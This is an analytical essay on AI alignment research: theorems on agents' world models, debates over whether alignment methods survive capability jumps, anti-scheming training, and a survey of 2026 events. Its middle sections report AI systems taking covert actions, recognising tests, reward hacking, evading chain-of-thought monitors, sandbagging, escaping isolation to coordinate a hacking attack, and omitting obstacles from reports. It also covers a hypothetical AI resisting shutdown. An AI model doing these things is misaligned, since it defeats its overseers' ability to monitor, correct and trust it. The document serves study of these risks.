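Another way to make a theory apply to trained networks is to assume nothing about an agent's design and work out what follows from its good performance. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) takes this approach for agents that keep making good decisions when their circumstances change.

Here is a simple version of their method. A person will carry an umbrella if they think the chance of rain is above 50%. An observer who knows this rule, but not what the person believes about the weather, describes a series of imaginary days. On each one, a machine forces it to rain with probability q, and otherwise the weather takes its usual course. If the person believes the usual chance of rain is r, they will put the total chance at q + (1 − q)r. Suppose they start taking the umbrella once q passes 0.375. The total at that point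 must be 0.5, so r = 0.2. The observer has learned, without asking directly, that the person thinks the usual chance of rain is 20%. If the person always chooses well, the true chance is also 20%.

Richens and Everitt extend this to a whole network of causes and effects. They assume that:

- the agent decides well under every mixture of simple changes to the variables in its environment, and knows which change has happened
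- the best decision depends on those circumstances
- the agent's decision affects how well it does but doesn't affect the environment, just as an umbrella doesn't affect the rain.

They prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, an optimal agent's decisions determine the complete causal structure of everything that bears on its success, including which variable causes which, something correlational data usually can't settle. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered structure grow in proportion to its shortfall.

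The assumption about umbrellas and rain rules out most of the agents that people worry about, because those agents' actions would change the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Its agent acts step by step in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see its current state and can get from any state to any other, and the environment's rules never change. Users give the agent goals, each of which is a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

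They assume nothing about how people built or trained the agent. They also don't require it to have the consistent preferences that classical theories of rationality demand, which they say current AI agents lack.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain new state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

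√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The idea is to give the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and see which way it tries. Suppose a robot has to pull an unreliable lever 100 times. Before it starts, it must commit to either "the lever will work at most k times" or "the lever will work more than k times". As k increases, a competent robot will switch from the second to the first when k is near the number of successes it should expect. If it switches at about 20, the lever works about 20% of the time.

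Suppose P = 0.2 and an agent does at least 90% as well as possible. If it can handle 11 subgoals in a row, the estimate of P could be off by as much as 0.19, which makes it nearly worthless. The maximum error falls to 0.06 with 101 subgoals and 0.02 with 1,001. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have learned more about the world. An agent that cares only about the next step need not have learned any of these probabilities, because its choices show which action is more likely to work but not how likely.

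The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is one in a thousand, the agent with 101 subgoals could be wrong by 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. This matters for safety because such an agent could be very capable and still badly misjudge how likely a rare accident is.

The two results are good evidence that exact laws can hold for messy systems. They apply to any trained network that satisfies their assumptions, and Shah doubted that a theory like MIRI's could offer this. Richens and colleagues also report that their algorithms recovered accurate models from agents that fell well short of the competence the theorem requires.

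However, applying the 2025 theorem requires knowing the agent's goal as well as its behaviour. Richens and colleagues contrast their method with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of the world. Someone investigating a possibly deceptive AI may not know its goal or its model. The AI might pursue every goal it receives during testing, which would reveal an excellent model of the world but not what the AI would do if nobody could stop it.

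The theorem shows that someone could reconstruct a model from the agent's choices, but not that an interpretability researcher would find a recognisable model among the network's parameters. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, and notes that people can view even a policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing one. Models may also differ in which parts of the world they represent and in how much detail. Richens and colleagues avoid this difficulty by starting with a list of states, but a network that learns from video has to learn what to represent.

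### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell work on that problem. A simple example shows why they expect very different minds to pick out the same natural latents.

Imagine a bent coin that someone tosses ten thousand times. Call the first half of the tosses X₁ and the second half X₂, and let Λ be the coin's bias, the chance that it lands heads. Λ is very nearly a natural latent, because it meets two conditions:

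- Either half is enough to work out Λ almost exactly, by counting the heads.
- Once Λ is known, one half gives no further help in predicting the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Now suppose an alien summarises the tosses in its own way, and its summary M also explains everything the two halves have in common. Once the alien knows M, seeing the first half doesn't help it predict the second. But either half is enough to work out the bias. If M left the bias uncertain, the alien could learn it from the first half and predict the second half better, which contradicts the assumption about M. So M must contain the bias, whatever the alien's mind is like.

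Interpretability researchers would like guarantees of this kind, because they give a reason to expect a particular concept inside a network before anyone looks. Wentworth and Lorell describe a few other results in the December 2025 update to *The Plan*. One is that information travelling a long way through a system must be approximately conserved, as the energy of a gas is. In some cases, their conditions also determine how to divide a system into parts, such as dividing an electronic circuit into wires and transistors.

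They acknowledge that the theory is incomplete. Their mathematics can identify which quantities belong in a high-level description, but it gives little help in finding the laws that connect them. For a gas, it identifies the right quantities but not the gas law. It also doesn't show how a mind should represent the information. They understand even less about how patterns in the data end up inside a network during training, which is the part that would connect the theory to real AI systems.

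Some readers of the update thought even this was too optimistic. One complained that Wentworth and Lorell understood some "extremely toy cases a bit better" and now believed a definitive theory of concepts was near. This reader compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many different ideas. Another said the theory lumps together very different things, such as a particular tree and the category "tree", which students of language learn to distinguish at the start.

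One of Wentworth and Lorell's clues is that people describe so many systems with diagrams of boxes and connecting lines. They want to know why, and whether this reflects something general about the world. A reader suggested that it may only reflect what people can follow. No textbook has a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need countless arrows and nobody would understand it.

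Wentworth and Lorell call the search for the next step wide open, so the charge that they think they are nearly finished is unfair. The complaint about toy cases is stronger, because people already knew the right summary for a gas or a bent coin, and the theory has only confirmed it. A harder test would be to predict a concept that nobody had looked for and then find it in several networks with different designs. Wentworth and Lorell do propose to train different networks on the same kind of data and look for shared representations. If equally capable networks had little in common, that would count heavily against the theory.

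Even a correct account of the best concepts might not describe a real network. Wentworth and Lorell expect to need something like singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn. One reader objected that its basic version describes a learner that considers every possible setting of the network, whereas training improves one setting by small steps. If a solution had a thousand parts that were useless until all were in place, it would be practically impossible to find by small steps, however good it was. The theory would therefore have to explain which concepts training can reach as well as which are best.

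### Why progress is hard to judge

Altair, who works on agent foundations, explains why outsiders find the field so hard to assess. Mathematicians can choose any axioms, and a proof shows that a theorem follows from them. Scientists have observations to explain and test their theories by checking whether the predictions come true. Researchers in agent foundations want to understand something real, but they work almost entirely with mathematics and are still deciding which mathematical objects to study, so even a correct proof may turn out to be about the wrong thing.

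Altair can't experiment on powerful agents because they don't exist yet, and he thinks creating one to learn from it would be far too dangerous. But he doesn't think he lacks data. He argues that people already know the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms they use, but not what these will lead to. His model is the theory of computation, which people developed before they had general-purpose computers. He described Turing as trying to understand computation in order to build better machines. A reader pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics and that his practical work came later. This correction makes the example a more impressive case of theory leading to technology, but a less useful guide to aiming for that result.

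The commenter who criticised Altair's essay at length asks why the theory can't begin with existing agents. Researchers can study people, and they can run cheap experiments on AI models that are somewhat intelligent and somewhat agentic. If a theory doesn't apply to either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first AGI. Researchers also have to find out by observation how far a given system behaves like an agent at all. Computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, since people have failed to formalise many other ideas that seemed just as clear.

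Altair replied that by "experiments" he had meant things like training neural networks, and that he constantly checks whether his assumptions match reality. After a little over three years he didn't yet have a theory that made strong claims, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. Once he had one, he would look for concrete ways to apply it. In another reply he said he wants the theory to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

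That is hard to reconcile with his essay, which says existing AI models don't show the phenomenon he is trying to understand. The reply sets the better standard because it would give outsiders something to check, and for now they have very little. Three years without a theory could mean either that Altair is making slow progress towards a great discovery or that there is nothing to discover. People deciding whether to support such work end up relying on their opinion of the researchers, as Dewey partly did with MIRI.

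One reader of the essay said that better evidence would be a surprising, testable theorem about a class of agents that includes humans. The theorems on world models come closest, but they concern what agents know rather than what they want. The same reader thought agents might resemble other complex systems, where researchers can prove some results but must learn the rest by observation or simulation. In that case, even developers with a very good theory would still have to run a network to find out much of what it does.

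## Whether present alignment methods will hold for more powerful systems

Until someone finds a theory of agents that applies to trained networks, developers have to rely on direct methods. If they plan to use those methods on every system they build, the methods must keep working up to superintelligence. Under the bootstrapping plan, the methods only have to work until moderately powerful AI has finished the foundational research. This lower standard is close to Carlsmith's aim in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which is to control AI systems' motivations and options well enough for people to use the systems' labour.

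The lower standard is still demanding because it covers AI that does research about as well as good human experts, on questions where people will have trouble checking the answers.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares expects present methods to fail when AI capability jumps. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that some team would eventually train an AI that works well far outside its training conditions. It would master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in each, much as people reached the Moon without evolving to be rocket engineers. Its alignment would be shallow and wouldn't carry over to the new conditions. Soares calls this the sharp left turn. He argues that the AI wouldn't have to rewrite itself for this to happen, since people pulled far ahead of chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

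He attributes the difference to what a system learns from its training. Many different kinds of training lead a system to the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, and a simple logical structure underlies them. Nothing comparably strong leads it to adopt the goals its developers had in mind, because it can reason equally well in pursuit of almost any goal.

Soares also thinks that better reasoning would undo some of the earlier training. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid stripping the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes much more capable and realizes that being shut down would stop it from achieving nearly any goal it has. It loses its habit of accepting shutdown, just as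 someone who comes to understand arithmetic loses a habit of getting certain sums wrong.

The comparison with wrong sums is the weak point. Accepting shutdown is a mistake only for an AI with another goal that shutdown would frustrate. If training had made the AI care about staying under human control, better reasoning would help it do so. Soares thinks training won't produce such an AI by default, so his argument depends on a claim about what goals training gives a network, which nobody can yet check directly.

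He also said in advance that rising scores on alignment tests would not change his mind, because he expected them before the turn and thought they would create a false sense of security. A technical understanding of intelligence could persuade him that he was wrong. So could AI that passed certain levels of capability with no sharp turn, though he didn't say which levels, only that he hoped to recognise them. He admitted that this was inconvenient, because people who doubt his argument would probably go on doubting it until too late. It also means that good test results on present systems can be only weak evidence against his argument, even if he is mistaken.

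### Repairing the methods at each step

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) reviews the replies to Soares. In one reply, Quintin Pope argues that human abilities grew rapidly because people began passing on knowledge at a far higher rate than other animals. He sees no reason to expect a second jump of the same kind, because that change could happen only once and language models already learn from what people have accumulated.

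In another reply, Beren Millidge reverses Soares's claim and argues that an AI's alignment could extend further than its abilities, because knowing what people want is usually easier than knowing how to bring it about. Someone with no idea how to make a plague can still be firmly against making one. Similarly, an AI that has learned human preferences could apply them to things that nobody yet knows how to do.

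A commenter on Byrnes's review argued that developers can fix alignment problems gradually. The commenter cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for training grows as the 20th power of the accuracy developers want. On that estimate, a 10% improvement takes nearly seven times as much computing power (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7), and a twofold improvement takes about a million times as much. If each model is only slightly better than the last, methods that work on one will probably work on the next, and developers can correct whatever goes wrong before building the next one. The commenter conceded that AI systems improving themselves could break this pattern.

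A small gain in accuracy can produce a large change in what a system can do. Zvi Mowshowitz gives an example in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A model that OpenAI released in November 2026 made a huge jump on the company's test of how far a model can cut the time needed to train a small language model. Mowshowitz took this as a sign of how quickly AI can go from being little help on a task to being very helpful.

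Repair also works only on failures that people notice while they can still correct the system. The reply is therefore stronger for the lower standard, which involves fewer steps and systems whose behavior people can still largely judge. Under the higher standard, the steps continue long after people can no longer judge the results.

### A different kind of system

Byrnes also doubts that present methods will carry over, in his case because he thinks the dangerous systems will learn in a way that today's language models don't.

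He asks readers to imagine a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new information, because they thought of ideas, kept the ones that made sense, and built on them. AI systems can do something similar when they have an external check on whether they are right, such as the rules of chess or a program that checks proofs. But people developed mathematics without such a program, and they also manage without one in law, business and military strategy.

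When Byrnes wrote his review, he thought that no publicly available AI had this combination of abilities to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake during a conversation, but that didn't change what it knew the next day. He contrasts this with humans, who went from stone tools to nuclear weapons over 100,000 years with much the same brains and without anyone retraining them. An AI that could learn this way would keep creating new options for itself, and so keep meeting situations that its developers never tested.

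Byrnes illustrates what could go wrong with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs humans and wants them to leave many descendants. She gives them a dislike of pain and a taste for sweet food, checks that they do well in prehistoric Africa, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and contraception. The drives she installed remain, but they now lead to behaviour she never expected. Byrnes thinks Ev is a closer analogy to AI developers than natural selection is, because she chooses the drives and the learning method herself.

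Ev left people alone for all that time, whereas developers can watch their systems and intervene. Byrnes accepts that this is a big difference. But people are involved in every step of AI's work today mainly because the AI needs them to judge its ideas, and he expects that need to end. He calls himself mostly pessimistic, though he thinks it is an open question whether an AI's good motives could survive this kind of learning.

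His argument bears on the lower standard. He expects language models to make alignment researchers perhaps 50% more productive, but he doesn't think AI will make them ten times as productive, or replace them, until it can learn on its own in the dangerous way. If he is right, present methods may not control an AI capable of finishing the foundations, and the bootstrapping plan depends on already having the alignment methods that this AI is supposed to help develop.

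So the two standards lead to different conclusions only if the big change, either Soares's jump or Byrnes's new kind of learning, arrives late enough.

| When the change comes | Lower standard | Higher standard |
|---|---|---|
| Never, or slowly enough for repairs | Within reach | Within reach only if people can keep finding the failures |
| After AI has finished the foundations | Within reach | Out of reach for present methods, though the new theory might replace them |
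| Before AI can do foundational research, or at the same time | Out of reach unless the methods happen to survive the change | Out of reach unless the methods happen to survive the change |

Byrnes wrote in early 2025, and AI has since done, or may have done, things he listed as undone. He noted that no AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. In November 2026 Mowshowitz mentioned in passing that someone had used Claude to produce a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The claimed proof is written for Lean, a program that checks proofs, so it belongs to the kind of work where Byrnes expected AI to do well. Better evidence against him would be a language model making lasting progress, with little human help, on a question whose answers no program can check, and agent foundations has many such questions.

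### Training against covert behaviour

The clearest measurement in favour of present methods comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules against covert behaviour before acting. They called an action covert if the model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. Across 26 tests that differed from the training examples, the share of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

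The training reduced covert actions about thirtyfold but did not eliminate them. The improvement carried over to new situations, as the lower standard requires. A research AI that acted covertly in 0.4% of its tasks would do so 40 times in 10,000, though the real rate might be much lower because the tests were meant to provoke such behaviour. People supervising a moderately powerful AI could tolerate a few dozen covert actions if they caught most of them, but even one missed covert action by a superintelligence might be too many.

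There is reason to distrust the same study's main result, because the researchers could not rule out that the models' awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and they did so more often after the training. When the researchers edited the reasoning to make a model more aware of being tested, it took covert actions less often, and making it less aware had the opposite effect.

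In December 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that more capable models notice the signs of an artificial test and adjust their behaviour to what they think developers expect, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026). But it also reported that models that reasoned more about how people were testing them respected warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. So a model that recognises tests does not always look better in them than it really is. OpenAI now wants to combine fixed tests, observation of real use, and AI auditors that search for bad behaviour, because each has gaps that the others may cover.

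Even a perfect record in realistic tests would be weak evidence that a system meets the higher standard. A system that could take control would be in a situation that no earlier system had faced, and developers can't safely reproduce it.

### Developers' overall ratings

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports that the company had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 had no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) also rates the risk from misalignment as low.

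These ratings are relevant to the lower standard because each new model comes closer to being a useful researcher. But a "low" risk rating is weaker evidence than it sounds. A model can pose little risk either because it has good motives or because it can't do much harm in secret, and only the good motives might carry over to a stronger system.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, faulted an earlier assessment that Anthropic had relied on instead of preparing a new risk report for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's reason was that the model was no more capable than one it had already assessed. The critique also objected that the AI judges who graded the model's behaviour were very similar to the model itself, so they might share its blind spots. It argued that Anthropic's evidence didn't fully support its reassurance, but it didn't claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

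Carrying a rating over from a similar model applies the argument, made in reply to Soares, that AI systems will change gradually. This is sensible as long as the new model is similar, but Soares and Byrnes expect that to stop being true.

Most such testing happens inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* pointed out in November 2026. These companies know their systems best, but they also want to release them. That month Anthropic itself published a paper on gaps in current tests, which often cover only a model's answer to a single request and miss what happens as a conversation develops.

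In outside testing, the start-up Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Gray Swan says it funds this work itself and reaches its own conclusions, although one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

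The spread is more informative than the ranking, because cheating rates differ by a factor of nearly eighty among models of the same generation. Developers therefore seem able to suppress this kind of cheating if they work at it, which is encouraging for the lower standard. But a method can work well at one company while another sells a model that cheats more than half the time. The result provides very little evidence about the higher standard, because people still understand any scenario in which Gray Swan can tell that a model has cheated.

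### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other AI systems to check it for signs of bad intentions. This monitoring is one of the main ways to use an AI that people don't fully trust, so it matters a great deal to the lower standard.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better aligned than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations of more than 54,000 tasks of the kind OpenAI staff give to the company's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

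But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor. Astra could control what it wrote in its chain of thought better than Sol could, and was less likely to put anything incriminating there. The monitors did not detect when Astra underperformed on purpose at testers' instruction, and they sometimes missed certain kinds of sabotage that testers told it to carry out. In the system card, OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

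OpenAI stressed that testers had mostly instructed Astra to evade the monitors, and said it saw no sign of the model hiding secret messages in ordinary text. It thought the danger might be limited mainly to tasks that need less reasoning. The tests are therefore much stronger evidence of Astra's ability to evade monitors than of its inclination to do so.

The two findings are hard to interpret together, because fewer flags could mean that the model misbehaves less or that it leaves fewer traces when it does. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong discussion of the system card, expresses doubt that all of the apparent improvement in behaviour is good news.

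An outside test also complicates OpenAI's claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute later published a result that The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on simulated targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Part of the increase may come from skill, since Sol could have started attacks it was unable to finish. Even so, the people at risk from such attacks are no better off if a model becomes more skilled without becoming correspondingly more restrained.

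Astra's design raises a further problem because it uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal activity through the same layers several times and can therefore do more of their work before writing anything down. The safety experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, fearing that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI developments, urged OpenAI to lead work on a shared industry standard. OpenAI attributes most or all of the loss of monitorability to other causes, but *GPT-6 Astra* also casts doubt on that explanation.

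Whatever the cause in Astra's case, the example gives Byrnes's argument some support. Chain-of-thought monitoring works only on systems that do their important thinking in readable text. A company could make that thinking unreadable by changing the design to save money, even without a jump in capability. Researchers could still meet the lower standard if developers kept the reasoning readable for a few more years, or found other ways to inspect it. The higher standard can't depend on readable reasoning, because there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to think in sentences people can follow.

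### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems when a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

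The agents had been given a hacking task, so the attack is not evidence that they would have hacked unprompted. But the limits on where they could act and whom they could contact failed. Those limits matter for the lower standard because the bootstrapping plan would put thousands of AI systems to work on research at once. If separate copies can coordinate without permission, developers can't count on one copy to expose another's mistakes.

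OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. The attack had ended on the 13th, and Hugging Face had disclosed it on the 16th. People had time to respond because the agents did limited damage and didn't try to take over anything that would have stopped the response. A more capable group of agents with worse aims might do serious damage or block the response in less than nine days.

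Supporters of either view can therefore cite the incident as evidence. Someone who shares Soares's outlook can point out that the safeguards failed as soon as the agents had both the skill and a reason to get around them. Someone who trusts gradual repair can answer that the failure was early and survivable, and that OpenAI learned from it. Both descriptions are accurate, but the incident favours gradual repair only if the fixes also prevent failures that differ from this one. The months since then provide a small test of whether they do.

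In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would disclose such cases. OpenAI also published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Later that month it held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI also temporarily paused training of its most capable systems, and cut off their internet access before resuming.

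OpenAI caught the problem before the public had the model, which is how supporters of the repair process say it works. Of the recent failures, this one is the best evidence for the lower standard. But OpenAI had just described GPT-6.1's predecessor as a significant step forward in alignment, so progress in one model evidently did not guarantee progress in the next.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

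Mowshowitz also suspects that the model held back on some tests of biological knowledge. Its scores on OpenAI's own tests fell slightly, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. This is a guess, and different tests can easily disagree. If he is right, developers would also be losing track of how capable their systems are, and could miss when AI becomes able to do foundational research or too powerful for direct methods. For now, he accepts that monitors with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

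## Whether AI can do foundational research and people can check it

To be useful for the bootstrapping plan, a research AI would have to behave well and make progress on the theory of agents, and people would have to be able to tell that progress from a convincing mistake. In 2026 AI systems became very good at proving theorems, but proving theorems is only part of agent foundations.

### Scores, experiments and arguments

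In his 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Tasks with a score, which he calls "number go up" tasks, are the easiest to check. For example, developers can test a change to a network's training by measuring whether the network gets better at predicting text from the internet.

Ordinary science is harder to check because scientists have to use their judgement to decide whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean, which no single number can show. But their interpretations usually lead to testable predictions, and other people can check their mathematics. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly strong record in these fields, where experts have come to agree about a great deal.

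Conceptual research, which people have to judge mainly by argument, is the hardest to check. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements persist and he thinks the human record looks much weaker. Within alignment, he includes theories of agency, criticism of methods that nobody can test yet, and the overall case that a system is safe.

This classification depends on how people can check the work, regardless of how much imagination it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity required radically new concepts, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test its predictions. Research can become easier to check over time. For example, people could only argue about deceptive AI until models became capable enough to experiment on.

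One reader of the essay thought this made ordinary science look too easy to automate. The reader wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they use as signals, and found two figures, about one millisecond and about ten. The reader suspected that the shorter figure measured how long the chemical took to drift out of the gap between the cells. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both numbers, so someone had to realise that one of them measured the wrong thing.

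Carlsmith replied that once an AI has suggested this explanation, people can probably test it. The reader answered that this works only for suggestions the AI makes. If someone asks an AI whether a paper lacks an important idea, they can usually check any idea it names, but they have nothing to check if it says the paper is fine. This problem particularly affects agent foundations, because much of the work is looking for concepts that nobody has thought of.

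### Which parts of the theory a machine can check

Agent foundations research combines several tasks, and people have to check each one differently. Logical induction, MIRI's market-based theory of uncertainty about mathematics, is an example.

| Part of the work | Example from logical induction | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The algorithm meets the market criterion | A program can check every step |
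| Formal statement | The computer code expresses the theorem people meant | Someone who understands both compares them |
| Definition | The criterion captures what is good about good reasoning | Argument and test cases |
| Application | A given AI system meets the criterion | Experiments, if anyone can design them |
| Choice of question | Logical uncertainty matters for alignment | Mostly argument and hindsight |

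A made-up theorem about the shutdown problem shows how a correct proof can be useless. Suppose researchers give an agent the same score, s, whether or not someone presses its shutdown button. Preventing the press takes effort, which lowers the score by c > 0. The theorem is that an agent that always chooses the highest-scoring option will not prevent the press. The proof is that leaving the button alone scores s, preventing the press scores s − c, and s > s − c.

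A proof-checking program would accept this proof. But the theorem applies to a trained network only if the network chooses by comparing the scores that researchers assigned. Training strengthens whatever habits earned reward, which might include the network keeping itself running. As Richens and colleagues point out, current AI agents don't have the consistent preferences that classical theories of rationality require. The assumption is therefore false for existing systems, and checking the proof more carefully would never reveal this.

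The word "prevent" is also ambiguous. An agent might make its users so fond of it that they never want to press the button. Whether that counts as preventing them from pressing it depends on the definition, and a program can't determine which definition researchers should have chosen.

Published theorems have similar limits. Richens and Everitt, for example, explicitly assume that an agent's decisions don't affect its environment. The danger is greater if an AI workforce produces thousands of theorems and an assumption like this is hidden in a definition that nobody has time to examine.

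### The mathematics of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by experts. OpenAI warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to tell without expert review whether such proofs were correct. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which each result solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one.

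The August results came from an early version of Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its previous model's prices. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The model then translated each argument into Lean so that a program could check it.

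OpenAI released far more in October, publishing 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of them came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

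Outsiders could check some of these releases much more easily than others.

| OpenAI's claim in 2026 | What outsiders had to check it with |
|---|---|
| Ten results, August | Papers and a Lean proof of each result |
| Navier–Stokes problem, September | A paper and a Lean proof that doesn't match it |
| 722 manuscripts, early October | Papers, with Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |
| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis, late October | The AI's output |
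| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, late October | Nothing yet, because OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof |

The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that also affected the other two. It revised fourteen more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These seventeen are about 2% of the 722 papers in the collection, but one day is not long enough to review them all. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worried mainly about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

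Even the results with Lean proofs needed human attention. In October a team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, showed that the Lean proof does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is therefore probably harmless, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* points out. But anyone who read the paper and relied on the Lean check would have been trusting an argument that no program had checked.

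Lean also doesn't check whether an idea is new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This makes the proofs weaker evidence that AI can invent the concepts a new theory needs, though it doesn't make them less valid.

A correct proof can still be hard to understand. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the October paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, dismissed some of the writing as AI garbage, though another mathematician thought the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better than before. Mathematicians can sometimes accept a result they don't understand, but developers would find it harder to apply a theory of agents they didn't understand, because they would have to work out whether its assumptions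 fit their own system.

The October papers may be weak evidence that AI can also choose research questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of the problems itself. Those problems were very specific or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer when asked, and it hasn't published the prompts.

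The year's results are strong evidence that AI can do the proof part of foundational research, and probably do it cheaply. They are much weaker evidence that AI can come up with the right definitions. Mathematicians had worked out definitions for the terms in most of the famous problems long before AI tried to solve them, but nobody has done this for "agent" or "goal".

### Research without an exact question

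Some researchers get good results from AI by supplying the ideas themselves. In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026) describe writing a mathematical paper with AI in three weeks rather than the months it would normally have taken. They gave the AI high-level sketches of the proofs, and it wrote rigorous versions. A theorist who already has a promising definition could work the same way.

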